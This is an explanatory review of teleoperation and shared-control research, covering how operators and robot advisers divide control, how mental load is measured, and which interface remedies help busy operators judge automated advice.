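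The study had 11 people and no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of refusals from differences between the operators. People who were slower to understand the vehicle would receive more refusals and take longer to learn when to hand over. Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn inferred the extra mental effort from interviews rather than measuring it.

### Sharing the controls from moment to moment

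In some newer systems, operators don't have to change mode as a separate step. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, let people use a gamepad to correct a robot arm while a pretrained model was moving it. The model has full control whenever the operator is not touching the gamepad. It produces the arm's next movements from camera pictures and a written instruction, such as to stack some cups. It performs familiar tasks well but often fails when objects are in unfamiliar places.

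The researchers tested three ways of combining the two when the operator does steer. With takeover, the operator's command replaces the model's completely. With equal blending, the arm follows the average of the two commands. With agreement-based blending, the model's share depends on the angle *θ* between the two commands:

model's share = 1 / (1 + e^(−6 cos *θ*))

The model has 99.8% of the control when its command and the operator's point the same way, half when they are at a right angle, and 0.2% when they point in opposite directions. Its share drops steeply around the right angle, so it still has 95% when the commands differ by 60 degrees. An operator who wants a moderate correction may therefore have to push much further to one side than they want the arm to go.

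Equal blending has a different weakness. If the model commands the arm to move left and the operator pushes equally hard to the right, the commands cancel and the arm stays still. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of blending can also steer the arm into an obstacle, for example when the operator steers toward one side of it and the model steers toward the other.

Fourteen people did two tasks in a simulator, and 13 of them did two with a real arm, which they watched through a webcam. They did not know which method was active.

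| | Success, simulator | Success, real arm | NASA-TLX, simulator | NASA-TLX, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | – | – |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 49.0 | 53.8 |
| Takeover | 65.5% | 77.4% | 32.2 | 36.2 |
| Equal blending | 44.0% | 64.3% | 53.1 | 38.5 |
| Agreement-based blending | 75.0% | 67.2% | 31.1 | 41.2 |

On the real arm, all three methods were significantly more successful than teleoperation or the model alone, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The gap was very large with takeover. The methods succeeded because the model could do parts of tasks that it could not finish. The operator moved the arm out of trouble and let go, and the model continued from a position it could handle. Operators steered for less than half of the time.

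In the simulator, equal blending was no more successful than teleoperation and no less demanding. One simulator task required people to push against the model for a long time, which is when it works worst. Of the 14 participants in the simulator, 7 ranked agreement-based blending first and 6 ranked takeover first. With the real arm, takeover received 6 of the 13 first-place rankings, equal blending 4, agreement-based blending 3 and teleoperation none.

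Takeover is a form of human-initiative control in which the operator takes control by moving the stick instead of pressing a button. The model never takes the arm away from an operator who is steering, which prevents the conflict over movement that occurred with the robot in the university building. The gripper needed a separate rule because an operator may close it and then let go of the stick. On the real arm, the model could not reverse the operator's gripper command for 5 seconds, which reduced accidental drops.

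Time limits account for some of shared control's advantage over teleoperation. People had 50 seconds for each attempt with the real arm, and successful teleoperated attempts took 42 seconds on average, so many slower attempts must have run out of time. In a separate simulation, expert operators completed 47% of subtasks by teleoperation under a short time limit and 87% when the limit was tripled. A rescue crew may also face deadlines, but a crew with more time would probably gain less from sharing control.

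Skilled operators also gained less in accuracy. In another set of simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time by teleoperation and between 92.6% and 97.4% of the time with the shared methods. Successful attempts took 11 to 13 seconds with the shared methods, compared with 46 by teleoperation. For someone who rarely fails by hand, sharing control may mean finishing faster but failing slightly more often.

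Some experts still prefer to drive by hand. Zhou and colleagues also tested a man with quadriplegia who had long experience of controlling robot arms. With the real arm, he was as successful using the shared methods as he was by teleoperation, and he finished about 15% faster with the shared methods. But he rated his workload at 27.5 for teleoperation and between 36.7 and 44.2 for the shared methods, and he ranked teleoperation first. He had no training with the shared methods and did not know which one was active, so he had to find out how the arm would respond each time. More practice might have changed his mind, or he may have preferred to keep control.

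## How is mental load measured, and does it make the joint decision worse?

Researchers measure mental load by asking operators about it, adding a second task, or recording pupil size or brain activity. These measures can give different results for the same people doing the same task. People usually report less load when a robot does more of the driving. Competing tasks make people check automation less, but there is little evidence on whether load makes robot operators accept wrong advice or reject right advice. A person using an automated aid often makes worse decisions than the better of the two would alone. This happens even when the person has plenty of time and nothing else to do, so load can't be the whole explanation.

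### Four measures of load

Many researchers average the six NASA-TLX ratings (mental, physical and time demand, performance, effort and frustration) to get a "raw" score. Someone who rates mental demand at 90 and everything else at 30 gets the same raw score, 40, as someone who rates everything at 40, although only the first may have been too busy to think about a recommendation.

People also fill in the questionnaire after the task, so the score can't show a peak in load during the ten seconds when the advice arrived. The performance and frustration ratings depend partly on how well the task went. An aid that prevents failures can therefore lower the score without freeing any of the operator's attention.

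Researchers can measure an operator's spare attention by adding a second task, such as tapping a rhythm or doing sums, and telling the operator to put the driving first. If the driving becomes harder, performance on the second task should get worse. The method measures load during the drive, but only if people follow the instructions, and those who are used to doing two things at once may show little change. The second task also adds load of its own. Chiou and colleagues told people in their simulator to prioritize the second task, so a heavier load could have shown up in their driving instead.

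Pupils widen when people think hard, and an eye tracker can record this many times a second without interrupting anyone. But pupils also react strongly to light, and the brightness of a robot's video changes whenever the robot leaves a dark room or the operator adjusts the headlights.

In the delay experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues, EEG recordings of brain activity changed at shorter delays than driving performance did, so EEG may reveal load that operators can still compensate for. However, blinking, clenching the jaw and turning the head also produce electrical signals, which can obscure the brain's. An operator wearing a radiation mask and looking from screen to screen would produce many of these interfering signals.

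### When the measures disagree

Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, used three of these measures in one experiment. They asked 24 people to steer a robot arm in the next room so that its gripper followed a marker along a wavy line for ten seconds. At the same time, participants tapped a rhythm from memory on the space bar. The software also steered the arm, and the arm moved to a weighted average of the two positions:

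arm's position = *g* × software's position + (1 − *g*) × operator's position

Here *g* is the software's share of the control. The main comparison was between shares of 20% and 80%.

| | Software has 20% | Software has 80% | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the marker | 2.16 cm | 0.83 cm | below 0.001 |
| Tapping error, short gaps | 7.5% | 5.5% | 0.30 |
| Tapping error, long gaps | 8.1% | 6.8% | 0.36 |

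People reported significantly less load on the NASA-TLX when the software had more control. Their tapping did not improve significantly, and an index based on the rhythm of their pupils' movements hardly changed (p = 0.77). Pan and colleagues say researchers still don't know which measure, if any, shows the true load.

The tapping result is weaker evidence against a drop in load than it may seem. The margin of error allows for a true improvement of almost 6 percentage points on the short gaps, or a slight worsening. The tapping may also have been too easy. People steering without the software's help did about as well while tapping as when not tapping. If the two tasks hardly competed for attention, making the steering easier would do little to improve the tapping.

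People may also have felt less load because they were trying less hard. When the software has 80% of the control, a mistake by the operator moves the arm only a fifth as far. If the software's own position was perfect, the distances in the table mean that people's hands were about 2.7 centimetres off with low autonomy (2.16 / 0.8) and 4.2 centimetres off with high autonomy (0.83 / 0.2). Some of that apparent increase may come from the arm lagging behind its commands, but Pan and colleagues also suggest that people may put in less effort when automation is accurate. An operator who feels less load will not necessarily use the spare attention to check advice.

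Trust in the robot also rose with its share of the control. Pan and colleagues expected the link between load and trust to depend on how much control the robot had, but found no clear sign of this (p = 0.34). People who felt more load seemed to trust the robot less when it had most of the control, but 24 people are too few to settle the question. The software was very accurate, so it deserved the extra trust, but the experiment can't show whether a busy operator would notice untrustworthy software.

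### Driving, monitoring, judging advice and choosing who drives

A high workload score can come from driving the robot, monitoring it while it drives itself, judging its advice, or deciding who should drive. Most experiments measure the total workload. They are most informative about the workload of driving, because they compare doing a task by hand with letting the robot do part of it.

The largest difference comes from *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which ten beginners used a virtual-reality headset and hand controllers to drill into a concrete plate with a two-armed robot. In teleoperation, participants did everything. In the semi-autonomous mode, they chose the target, brought the drill close and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot lined the drill up and made the hole. The average raw NASA-TLX score was 61.7 in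 teleoperation and 32.9 in the semi-autonomous mode. Half of the participants started with each mode, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers did not test the difference statistically, but it is several times larger than typical differences between participants.

The scores fell by similar amounts on all six scales, with the smallest drop for physical demand (25 points) and the largest for effort (32.5 points). The share of attempts that succeeded also rose from 53% to 82%, and the average time for a successful attempt fell from 93 seconds to 39. Some of the drop in scores may therefore have come from failing less often and finishing sooner.

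In a separate test with fixed roles, success fell from 88% to 72% when people also had to line up the drill, and to 58% when they had to drill as well. Precise work seems to have been the hardest part for beginners, but the researchers did not report how mental load changed at each step.

In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints*, Lin, Chen and Huang (2026) had 18 people use a headset and hand controllers to operate a home robot with two arms, a moving base and an adjustable torso. In one of four tasks, participants collected laundry in a basket while the experimenter chatted with them, to divide their attention, about subjects such as hobbies and favourite places to travel. They rated this task as more mentally demanding than the other three, including one with a five-minute limit, and spent a significantly larger share of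 the time not controlling the robot.

Only the laundry task included a conversation, so the laundry itself may explain part of the difference. The robot gave no advice, and its autonomy did not vary. Still, the pauses show a way of coping with load that a questionnaire would miss. Stopping to answer a question is sensible if the robot can wait, but it wastes time if cranes are due back in twenty minutes. It may not be possible if the robot is driving itself.

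Handing over the driving replaces one kind of load with another. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes earlier findings that fully automating a task gives people an extra monitoring task, and that they are rather bad at monitoring for long periods. Short experiments are unlikely to reveal this problem. Pan and colleagues' participants followed the line for ten seconds at a time, and a successful semi-autonomous drilling attempt took well under a minute. Both were too short for anyone to get bored or lose track of what the robot was doing.

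None of these experiments isolates the load of judging advice. To isolate it, a researcher would have to give every participant the same information and ask only some of them to judge a recommendation as well. PATH-Net's lower workload scores don't measure it either, because they were ratings of expected workload.

The nearest evidence is about reported effort. In Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, 34 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and a computer imposed its own answer on half the trials. In an earlier experiment of this kind, the researchers had found that people reported less effort when the computer showed its confidence.

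The later experiment used an indirect measure of how much people felt in control. A sound followed each key press, and people who feel in control tend to judge the gap between press and sound as shorter than it is. The computer's reliability affected this feeling only when the computer showed its confidence. Vantrepotte and colleagues think displayed confidence helps people decide how much effort to make. That would help a busy operator, but people could not reject the imposed answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much effort it takes to decide whether to accept advice.

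In Chiou and colleagues' simulator, people reported slightly more workload when they could switch modes than when only the software could. This is the comparison that comes closest to isolating the load of choosing who drives.

### How load could make decisions worse

The usual argument is that a loaded operator checks advice less, notices less of the relevant information, and falls back on a crude rule such as always accepting or always rejecting. The corridor example shows how much harm each of these steps could do. The operator is right 70% of the time and the adviser 80%, and they disagree in 38 corridors out of 100. An operator who takes a second look in all 38, and is then right in 90% of those, gets about 90 of the 100 corridors right.

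Now suppose a second task leaves time to check only a third of the disagreements. The total falls to 83 if the operator accepts the advice in the unchecked cases, and to 77 if the operator rejects it. The adviser alone would get 80.

Less checking makes the joint decision worse in both cases, but the pair does worse than the adviser alone only if the operator rejects the unchecked advice. If the adviser were less accurate than the operator, always accepting unchecked advice would be the harmful rule. So load can remove most of the benefit of having two judges, but it makes the pair worse than the better judge alone only if the operator also handles unchecked advice badly.

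The evidence is strongest for the first step. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on complacency, which means watching automation too little to notice its faults. They concluded that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. An operator who steers one robot while another drives itself is in this position.

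Checking less can be the right choice, however. If an adviser is right 98 times out of 100 and each check takes 10 seconds, an operator who checks everything spends 1,000 seconds to catch two errors, or 500 seconds per error. A second task makes that time more valuable, so even a sensible operator would check less when busy. To show that load makes people check too little, researchers have to compare the harm from missed errors with what people achieved in the time they saved.

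The type of error matters too. In *Effects of Unreliable Automation and Individual Differences on Supervisory Control of Multiple Ground Robots*, Chen, Barnes and Kenny (2011) studied people who managed four simulated robots with an adviser called RoboLeader. RoboLeader coordinated the robots by changing their plans as the situation developed, according to the researchers' report for the US Army, *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Operator's Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. RoboLeader's recommendations were 60% or 90% reliable, and its errors tended to be false alarms for some people and misses for others.

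False alarms take up the operator's attention with recommendations that need checking, while misses require the operator to keep watching all four robots even when the adviser is silent. An overloaded operator could start ignoring alarms in the first case and stop watching the robots in the second, so a single reliability figure can hide two different problems.

Participants also had to answer messages and watch gauges. Their ability to control their attention affected how well they managed several tasks at once, especially the messages and gauges. This fits the idea that attention was scarce. But it is a difference between people, and it doesn't show that the same person would judge RoboLeader's advice less well when given more to do.

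There is less evidence that load narrows attention in a way that affects how people respond to advice. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, some people mostly looked for obvious signs of trouble. They may have been too busy with their second task to look for subtler ones, but people with only the robot to watch might do the same.

There is even weaker evidence that operators under load switch to cruder rules, such as always accepting or always rejecting advice. *Algorithm Reliance* describes people as more willing to use advice under a high workload. This could be a move towards always accepting it, or a reasonable response to their own judgement getting worse, as it mostly seems to have been in the face-matching experiment. None of these experiments tracked whether individual operators began to accept everything, or reject everything, as their load rose.

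### Doing worse than the aid with nothing else to do

The students who sorted products for Wiczorek and Meyer used advice badly even though they had up to 20 seconds for each picture and no other task. Each right answer improved their chance of a cash prize, and they had already practised with the aid on 80 pictures, learning each time whether they were right. This suggests that load is not the main reason why people use advice badly.

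Wiczorek and Meyer reported the results as d′. If people and aids are equally ready to call a product sound or faulty, the figures correspond to these percentages of right answers:

| | Good aid | Poor aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid alone | 90% | 70% |
| Students alone | 81% | 81% |
| Together, without feedback | 84% | 79% |
| Together, with feedback | 89% | 79% |

Telling students after each picture whether they were right nearly closed the gap between them and the good aid, but made no difference with the poor one.

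Wiczorek and Meyer found that students' confidence in their own work did not predict how far they followed an aid, although the researchers had expected students to rely on the aid when they trusted it more than themselves. They suspect that the students treated the task as teamwork. The students may have felt that they had to contribute because the task was theirs, and that they should take some account of the assistant they had been given. If so, giving operators less to do would not help much, because they would still give the wrong weights to their own judgment and the aid's advice.

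The figures for the poor aid suggest another problem. The students judged products by the length of bars in a picture, so each student needed a cut-off between sound and faulty. Someone who uses an aid well moves the cut-off towards the aid's answer. In the same units as d′, the best shift is the natural logarithm of the aid's odds of being right, divided by the person's own d′:

best shift = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / 1.79 = 0.47

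The students' average shifts were between 0.2 and 0.6, so on average they gave the poor aid roughly the right weight. Assuming independent errors, they should have been right about 83% or 84% of the time with that weight if they had judged the pictures as well as before. They were right 79% of the time.

One explanation is that they looked at the bars less carefully once a cue was on the screen. They may also have followed the cue inconsistently, or been tired after judging 200 pictures. If they did look less carefully, the first step in the argument about load can happen without any load.

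### The same shortfall across hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, the meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments that MIT Sloan announced. Their October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the results. The two sets of experiments hardly overlap.

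Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of −0.35 means an average score 3.5 points lower.

| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

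The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. AI clearly helped people on average, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone. The shortfall is larger in the update, but the intervals overlap so much that it may not have grown.

The second comparison rests on much less evidence than the first. In the update, only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The results vary greatly between experiments, so the average is weak evidence about any particular robot and crew. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage of the automated review, which they call a sanity check rather than a formal test of the review's reliability.

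Choosing the better of two averages also exaggerates the shortfall a little. Suppose a person and an AI are equally good, and an experimenter measures each 30 times. One average will be higher by luck. A combination that is exactly as good as either will then appear to fall short by about 0.1 standard deviations. This effect disappears when one is clearly better, so it probably explains only a small part of the −0.35.

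The 2024 analysis found that people and AI together did better than the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. This may be because people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. The update gives this less support. In it, AI improved people's results by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when people were. When people are stronger, they are the better of the two, so a clear gain over the better of the two should also have appeared as a clear gain over people alone.

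Vaccaro and colleagues do not identify mental load as an influence in either analysis. In the update, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, although these experiments may also have differed in other ways.

The drilling robot divided the work in this way, and whether this improved the success rate depended on the conditions. In good conditions, the robot succeeded in 96% of attempts when it worked alone and 82% when beginners did part of the job. With half of the target area hidden, the robot succeeded in 56% of attempts alone and 77% with beginners. With three quarters hidden, it succeeded in 33% alone and 73% with beginners. Beginners working entirely by hand succeeded in only 53% of attempts even in good conditions, so the combination was probably better than either alone when the view was bad.

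The people working with the automation could choose a new target, correct the robot's position or make it try again. This must have taken attention, but Chen, Xu and colleagues measured workload only in good conditions, when the operators were least needed. Their results therefore don't show how much load people feel when the robot is failing, which a robot crew would want to know.

### When an aid frees attention

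An aid can also improve decisions by reducing load. If software takes over some of the work, the operator has more attention for everything else, including the software's advice. Two groups of experiments with robot teams support this, with some limits.

In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2011), people searched for victims with several robots, some of which failed during the search. One group had no alarms, one saw every alarm, and one saw only the most important alarm at any moment, a design meant to limit workload. The groups did not differ in how much area they searched or how many victims they found, but people who saw every alarm were quicker to notice failed robots and victims who came into view.

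The alarms signaled only robot failures, so the faster detection of victims suggests that the alarms freed people from watching for broken robots. Hiding information to reduce load can fail, since the group shown one alarm at a time did not get the same benefit. People who see every alarm can choose which one to deal with and know what else is waiting.

*Effects of automation on situation awareness in controlling robot teams* (Sycara, 2011) reviews experiments in which software took over different parts of a search. When software planned the robots' paths, operators found more targets and marked their positions more accurately, though there were signs that they knew slightly less about where the robots were and which way they were facing. When software captured the images, operators marked the positions less accurately. Operators learn how the pictures fit together by steering the camera,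 so automating that work may give them more time to judge advice but leave them with less knowledge for judging it.

Comparing people with and without an adviser can't separate these effects, because an adviser may give useful information, reduce the operator's other work and add a decision, all at once. Separating them would take four groups of operators who face the same choices of route:

| | No advice | Advice, sometimes wrong |
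|---|---|---|
| Operator drives by hand | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Software drives between choices | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Comparing group 1 with group 3 would show how much relief from driving improves people's own judgement, and comparing it with group 2 would show what advice does for people who get no relief. If load makes people check too little, group 4 should turn the camera to look again more often than group 2, and accept less wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. If people respond to relief mainly by trying less hard, as they may have done with the robot arm, group 4 would feel less load but check no more than group 2.

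The researchers would also need each operator's first answer, to know when the operator disagreed with the advice. Asking for it every time would add work and might make operators think harder than they normally would. The researchers could ask on a random third of the decisions and compare those with the rest.

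## What helps a busy operator judge advice better?

Operators may judge advice better if the software gives less of it, times it well or shows the evidence behind it, or if they have practised with an adviser that fails. Each remedy has helped somewhat in experiments, but usually required more time or attention. The evidence is weaker for software that takes over when the operator seems overloaded. The experiments tested wrong advice only in tasks other than operating robots, so none shows that a remedy helps robot operators catch an adviser's mistakes.

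### Advising only when it is likely to help

An adviser that comments on every decision takes up attention even when the operator would have decided correctly alone. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, trained software to withhold advice in such cases. They asked 1,096 people to estimate the chance that criminal defendants would break the terms of their pretrial release. Each person gave an estimate first, and the software showed its own only if it predicted that its estimate would be more accurate. It had learned to predict this from 6,250 earlier estimates in cases with known outcomes.

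| | No advice | Constant advice | Random advice | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown or withheld correctly | 52.5% | 42.0% | 58.4% | 74.1% |
| Accuracy score | 0.560 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.622 |
| Advice adopted exactly | – | 30.5% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| False alarms | 52.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 22.9% |
| Misses | 36.3% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 51.4% |

The accuracy score is 1 minus the error, so estimating a 30% chance that someone will break the terms scores 0.7 if they keep to them. Selective advice did significantly better than constant advice on this score and on another that penalises large errors more heavily. Advice at random moments did no better than constant advice, so the gain came from choosing the right moments.

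The last two rows show a serious drawback of selective advice. People classed fewer harmless defendants as high-risk, but they missed more of those who went on to break the terms. For a robot, a false alarm might mean stopping when the floor is safe, while a miss could mean driving into a hole. Noti and Chen trained their software to judge which estimate was closer to the truth, without treating either kind of mistake as worse. A robot's software would need to be trained to treat driving into a hole as the worse mistake. The published rates also imply that the software withheld about a third of the estimates that would have helped.

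People who happened to get less of the random advice followed it more often. This helps when the advice is good, but it could also make a rare wrong recommendation more persuasive.

The effect of withholding some advice may depend on how skilled people think they are. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. One group's adviser gave no advice on two of the first six decisions, while the other group's adviser gave advice on all six. Both groups received the same kind of advice on the last two. Among people who rated their own financial skill highly, the first group accepted this advice 53% of the time, compared with 38% for the second group. Among the rest, the rates were 68% and 73%, which did not differ significantly.

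All the advice was sound, so we can't tell from this experiment whether confident people also became more willing to accept bad advice. In the two cases where the other adviser stayed silent, the constant adviser often recommended switching from one good option to an equally good one. Part of the gain may have come from not contradicting confident people needlessly.

*The Value of AI Advice* (2024) also takes into account how likely the person is to accept the advice and what they lose by considering it. In the corridor example, with the operator 70% sure and the adviser 80%, switching to the advice raises the chance of being right from 37% to 63%. If acceptance doesn't depend on whether the advice is right, an operator who accepts half of such advice gains 13 percentage points on average, and one who accepts a fifth gains 5. If considering the advice takes four seconds, and each second of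 delay loses 2% of the value of deciding correctly, the delay reduces the gain by 8 points, so the software should advise only the first operator.

To give advice selectively, software needs information about what the operator intends. Asking each time would slow the operator down, but the software might infer the intended route from the steering. The software also needs a record of past outcomes, which rescue crews often lack. The nearest test with a robot is *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, in which selective alerts improved results and reduced workload, but those alerts signaled when supervisors should step in, not which route to take.

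### Giving explanations at the right moment

Instructions may also be easier to use if they arrive one step at a time. *Levels of explanation* (Kumar, Keidar and Edan, 2024) tested this with 60 students and a real telepresence robot in a mock clinic. The robot drove itself until it reached an obstacle, then stopped and gave the operator instructions for steering around it. Half the students had 70 seconds for each obstacle, and the others had no limit.

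At one obstacle, the robot listed all the turns in a single message beforehand. At the others, it gave four brief instructions or eight detailed ones, waiting for the operator to complete each step before giving the next. Both step-by-step versions led to fewer collisions, fewer wrong movements and faster completion than the single message, with or without the time limit. The researchers had expected brief instructions to work best under time pressure, but found no significant difference between four steps and eight when time was limited. Without the limit, the eight detailed steps led to fewer collisions and wrong movements than the four brief ones.

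Step-by-step instructions probably help because the operator doesn't have to remember a series of turns while steering. But the single message also left out when to drive forward, which may be part of why it helped less.

The instructions were always correct, and Kumar and colleagues counted any departure from them as a wrong movement. If an instruction had been bad, an operator who sensibly ignored it would have received a worse score. Step-by-step instructions may also make bad advice harder to catch, because the operator can't see where the whole manoeuvre leads. Showing the full route on a map first might solve this, though reading it would take a few seconds.

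An experiment without robots gives clearer evidence about timing. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026) had 32 people answer general-knowledge questions while software used skin conductance and mouse movements to detect when they were struggling. The software then offered an explanation written by a language model. People answered 62% of questions correctly when the help followed these signals, 55% when it came at random and 51% when the researchers deliberately mistimed it, compared with a baseline of 41%. Even badly timed help came with about half of the improvement seen with well-timed help. Skin conductance would be harder to interpret in a robot operator, because heat, exertion and protective gloves all affect it.

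A simpler option is to let operators ask for advice when they want it. According to *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier work found that this reduces over-reliance. But operators have to notice that they need help, and one who thinks the floor is clear has no reason to ask about it. Liu, Karoui and colleagues describe earlier surveys in which often fewer than 10% of respondents used optional explanations.

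### Showing the situation as well as the advice

To catch a mistake in the advice, an operator needs something to compare it with. In *Improving Human Situation Awareness in AI-Advised Decision Making* (2022), Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh asked 90 people to decide whether a probe should attempt a landing on Mars. Everyone saw charts of the proposed flight path, including the probe's speed and heating. Some also saw information about satellites, dust storms and the angle of entry. Each person made a decision, saw the computer's, and decided again, with no time limit.

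Without the extra information, people's first decisions typically matched the computer's 60% to 85% of the time. With it, they matched 80% to 95% of the time. Final agreement was about 90% either way, so people with the information had less need to change their answers. They reported more effort but less frustration. Asking people to mark each flight chart as good, bad or uncertain brought no significant improvement, and they tended to find it more demanding and frustrating than just looking at the charts.

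Srivastava and colleagues interpret the smaller number of changed answers as less over-reliance. But the computer was always right, so everyone who switched to its answer was correct to do so. The display did improve people's own first judgement, which they would need to recognise wrong advice. For a robot operator, the equivalent might be to show the laser scan behind an "impassable" warning. If the scan has an obvious gap where the floor is wet, the operator may see why the warning is doubtful.

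More information also gives operators more to look at. Chew, Kawamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive attention-based human machine interface system for teleoperation of industrial vehicle*, tried to reduce searching by choosing camera views automatically. They recorded where 57 licensed drivers looked while operating a simulated forklift as if from its cab, and divided the work into 14 stages, such as approaching a shelf or reversing with a load. During remote operation, the software did not track the operator's eyes. It estimated the current stage from the operator's use of the controls, then enlarged the two camera views that covered most of the places where the recorded drivers had looked at that stage.

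Another 29 people drove the simulated forklift remotely. They were faster and reported less workload with this display than with fixed views. A cruder version, which chose views using only the two most common points of attention, was worse than the fixed views. So a display that changes by itself can be worse than a fixed one if it chooses views poorly. Everyone had practised with the main display and used the displays in the same order, which gave the main display an advantage.

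Unlike a robot in rubble, a forklift repeats much the same cycle all day. Chew and colleagues also note that their system, unlike a person, cannot predict what drivers will need to see next. If the software gets the situation wrong, it may give wrong advice and enlarge a view that doesn't reveal the mistake. Their design reduces this danger by keeping small versions of all eight camera views on the screen.

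Operators can also control the view by turning their heads. In *Effects of Locomotion and Viewpoint Control on Immersive Robot Telepresence* (2026), people with a head-guided camera switched views about a fifth as often as people with a joystick-controlled one. More switching was associated with slower runs and more collisions, although people may have switched more because they were already in trouble. Neither this experiment nor the forklift one involved advice, so they provide only indirect evidence about how operators judge it. An operator who spends less effort finding the right view may have more attention left to check a recommendation.

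### Software that takes over from an overloaded operator

When an operator is too busy to judge advice, the software could act without asking. In *Human operator cognitive availability aware Mixed-Initiative control*, Petousakis, Chiou and colleagues (2021) added a webcam to the mode-switching software that Chiou and colleagues had built. The webcam measures how far the operator's head is turned to the side. If the operator is not facing the screen, the robot drives itself.

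Eight people explored a simulated disaster site with the old and new software while comparing drawings of objects. With the webcam, they gave slightly more correct answers about the drawings (8.5 vs. 7.6) and reported less workload (30.4 vs. 34.9), but neither difference was significant. Finishing times were almost identical.

The researchers saw one practical benefit from the new software. When noise disrupted the robot's laser scanner, the old software sometimes frustrated people by handing control back to them while they were busy with the drawings. The new software kept the robot driving itself. But the noise also made its autonomous driving worse, so stopping the robot might often be safer than relying on either a busy operator or a robot that could not sense its surroundings properly.

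Head direction is a crude sign of whether an operator is available. An operator who turns to a paper floor plan to check a recommendation will seem absent, and the robot may drive on while they are still working out whether it should. The software will also treat someone as available if they face the screen while thinking about a radio message. It averages the readings over time so that a brief glance has little effect, but more averaging also slows its response when the operator really does turn away. Switching control at the wrong time can put the operator and the robot in conflict over it.

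Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Shared Autonomy*, tried to detect the operator's emotional state instead. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used two real robot arms to handle blocks and test tubes. One group controlled both arms manually throughout. In the second, the geometry of the task triggered automatic help. In the third, software estimated emotions from facial video, heart signals and arm movements. If the combined probability of fatigue, frustration, stress and sadness stayed above a threshold for one second, one arm began moving towards its target by itself while the operator kept control of the other.

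| | By hand | Help triggered by geometry | Help triggered by emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focused or happy | 56.7% | 71.4% | 79.2% |
| Tired, frustrated, stressed or sad | 13.4% | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Average share of the test-tube task completed | 53% | 57% | 40% |
| Mental workload in the first task (0–10) | 4.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |

The first two rows come from labels participants gave while watching recordings of themselves. Liang and colleagues emphasise that people with emotion-triggered help were focused or happy more often. But that group completed the least of the test-tube task, the hardest of the tasks. Both kinds of help came with a higher workload at first, which the researchers attribute to participants learning how the arms would behave. With ten people in each group and no reported significance tests, any of these differences could be due to chance.

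Some participants who received automated help focused so hard on the camera picture that they missed the pop-up messages announcing it. The arm then moved unexpectedly, which led to minor conflicts over control. So the people most absorbed in the task may be the least likely to notice a warning that the software is about to act.

The software identified the operator's exact emotional state only 26% of the time. Since people were focused for most of the task, a program that always labeled them "focused" would have been right more often. We can't tell from this figure how often the help started wrongly, because the trigger only had to separate the four bad states from the rest. But Liang and colleagues report that some people looked tense when they were concentrating well, while others smiled when they were confused. Requiring the signal to last for a second doesn't solve this, because people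 can frown in concentration for much longer.

Even a much better detector would often raise false alarms, because bad states are uncommon. Suppose it catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of other moments. If operators are in a bad state 11% of the time, out of 1,000 moments it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 89. Almost half of its interventions would interrupt someone doing well. These errors would do less harm if the software postponed minor advice or slowed the robot than if it took over the controls.

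### Practice with faulty advice

Telling operators that an automated aid can fail may not be enough to make them watch for failures. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students were fairly busy, because they also had to record a reading every minute and respond to a symbol that appeared at unpredictable times.

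In one experiment, researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the later test, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had also experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault, the figures were 22% and 18%. The students who had only been warned seem to have learned more from the first miss in the test than from the warning.

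The training did not help with a different kind of mistake. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair, with about equal numbers from each group. In earlier faults, those who avoided the mistake had generally checked more of the relevant readings (89%) than those who made it (49%). But a fifth of those who made it had looked at all the evidence that proved the diagnosis wrong, so they needed help interpreting readings they had already checked.

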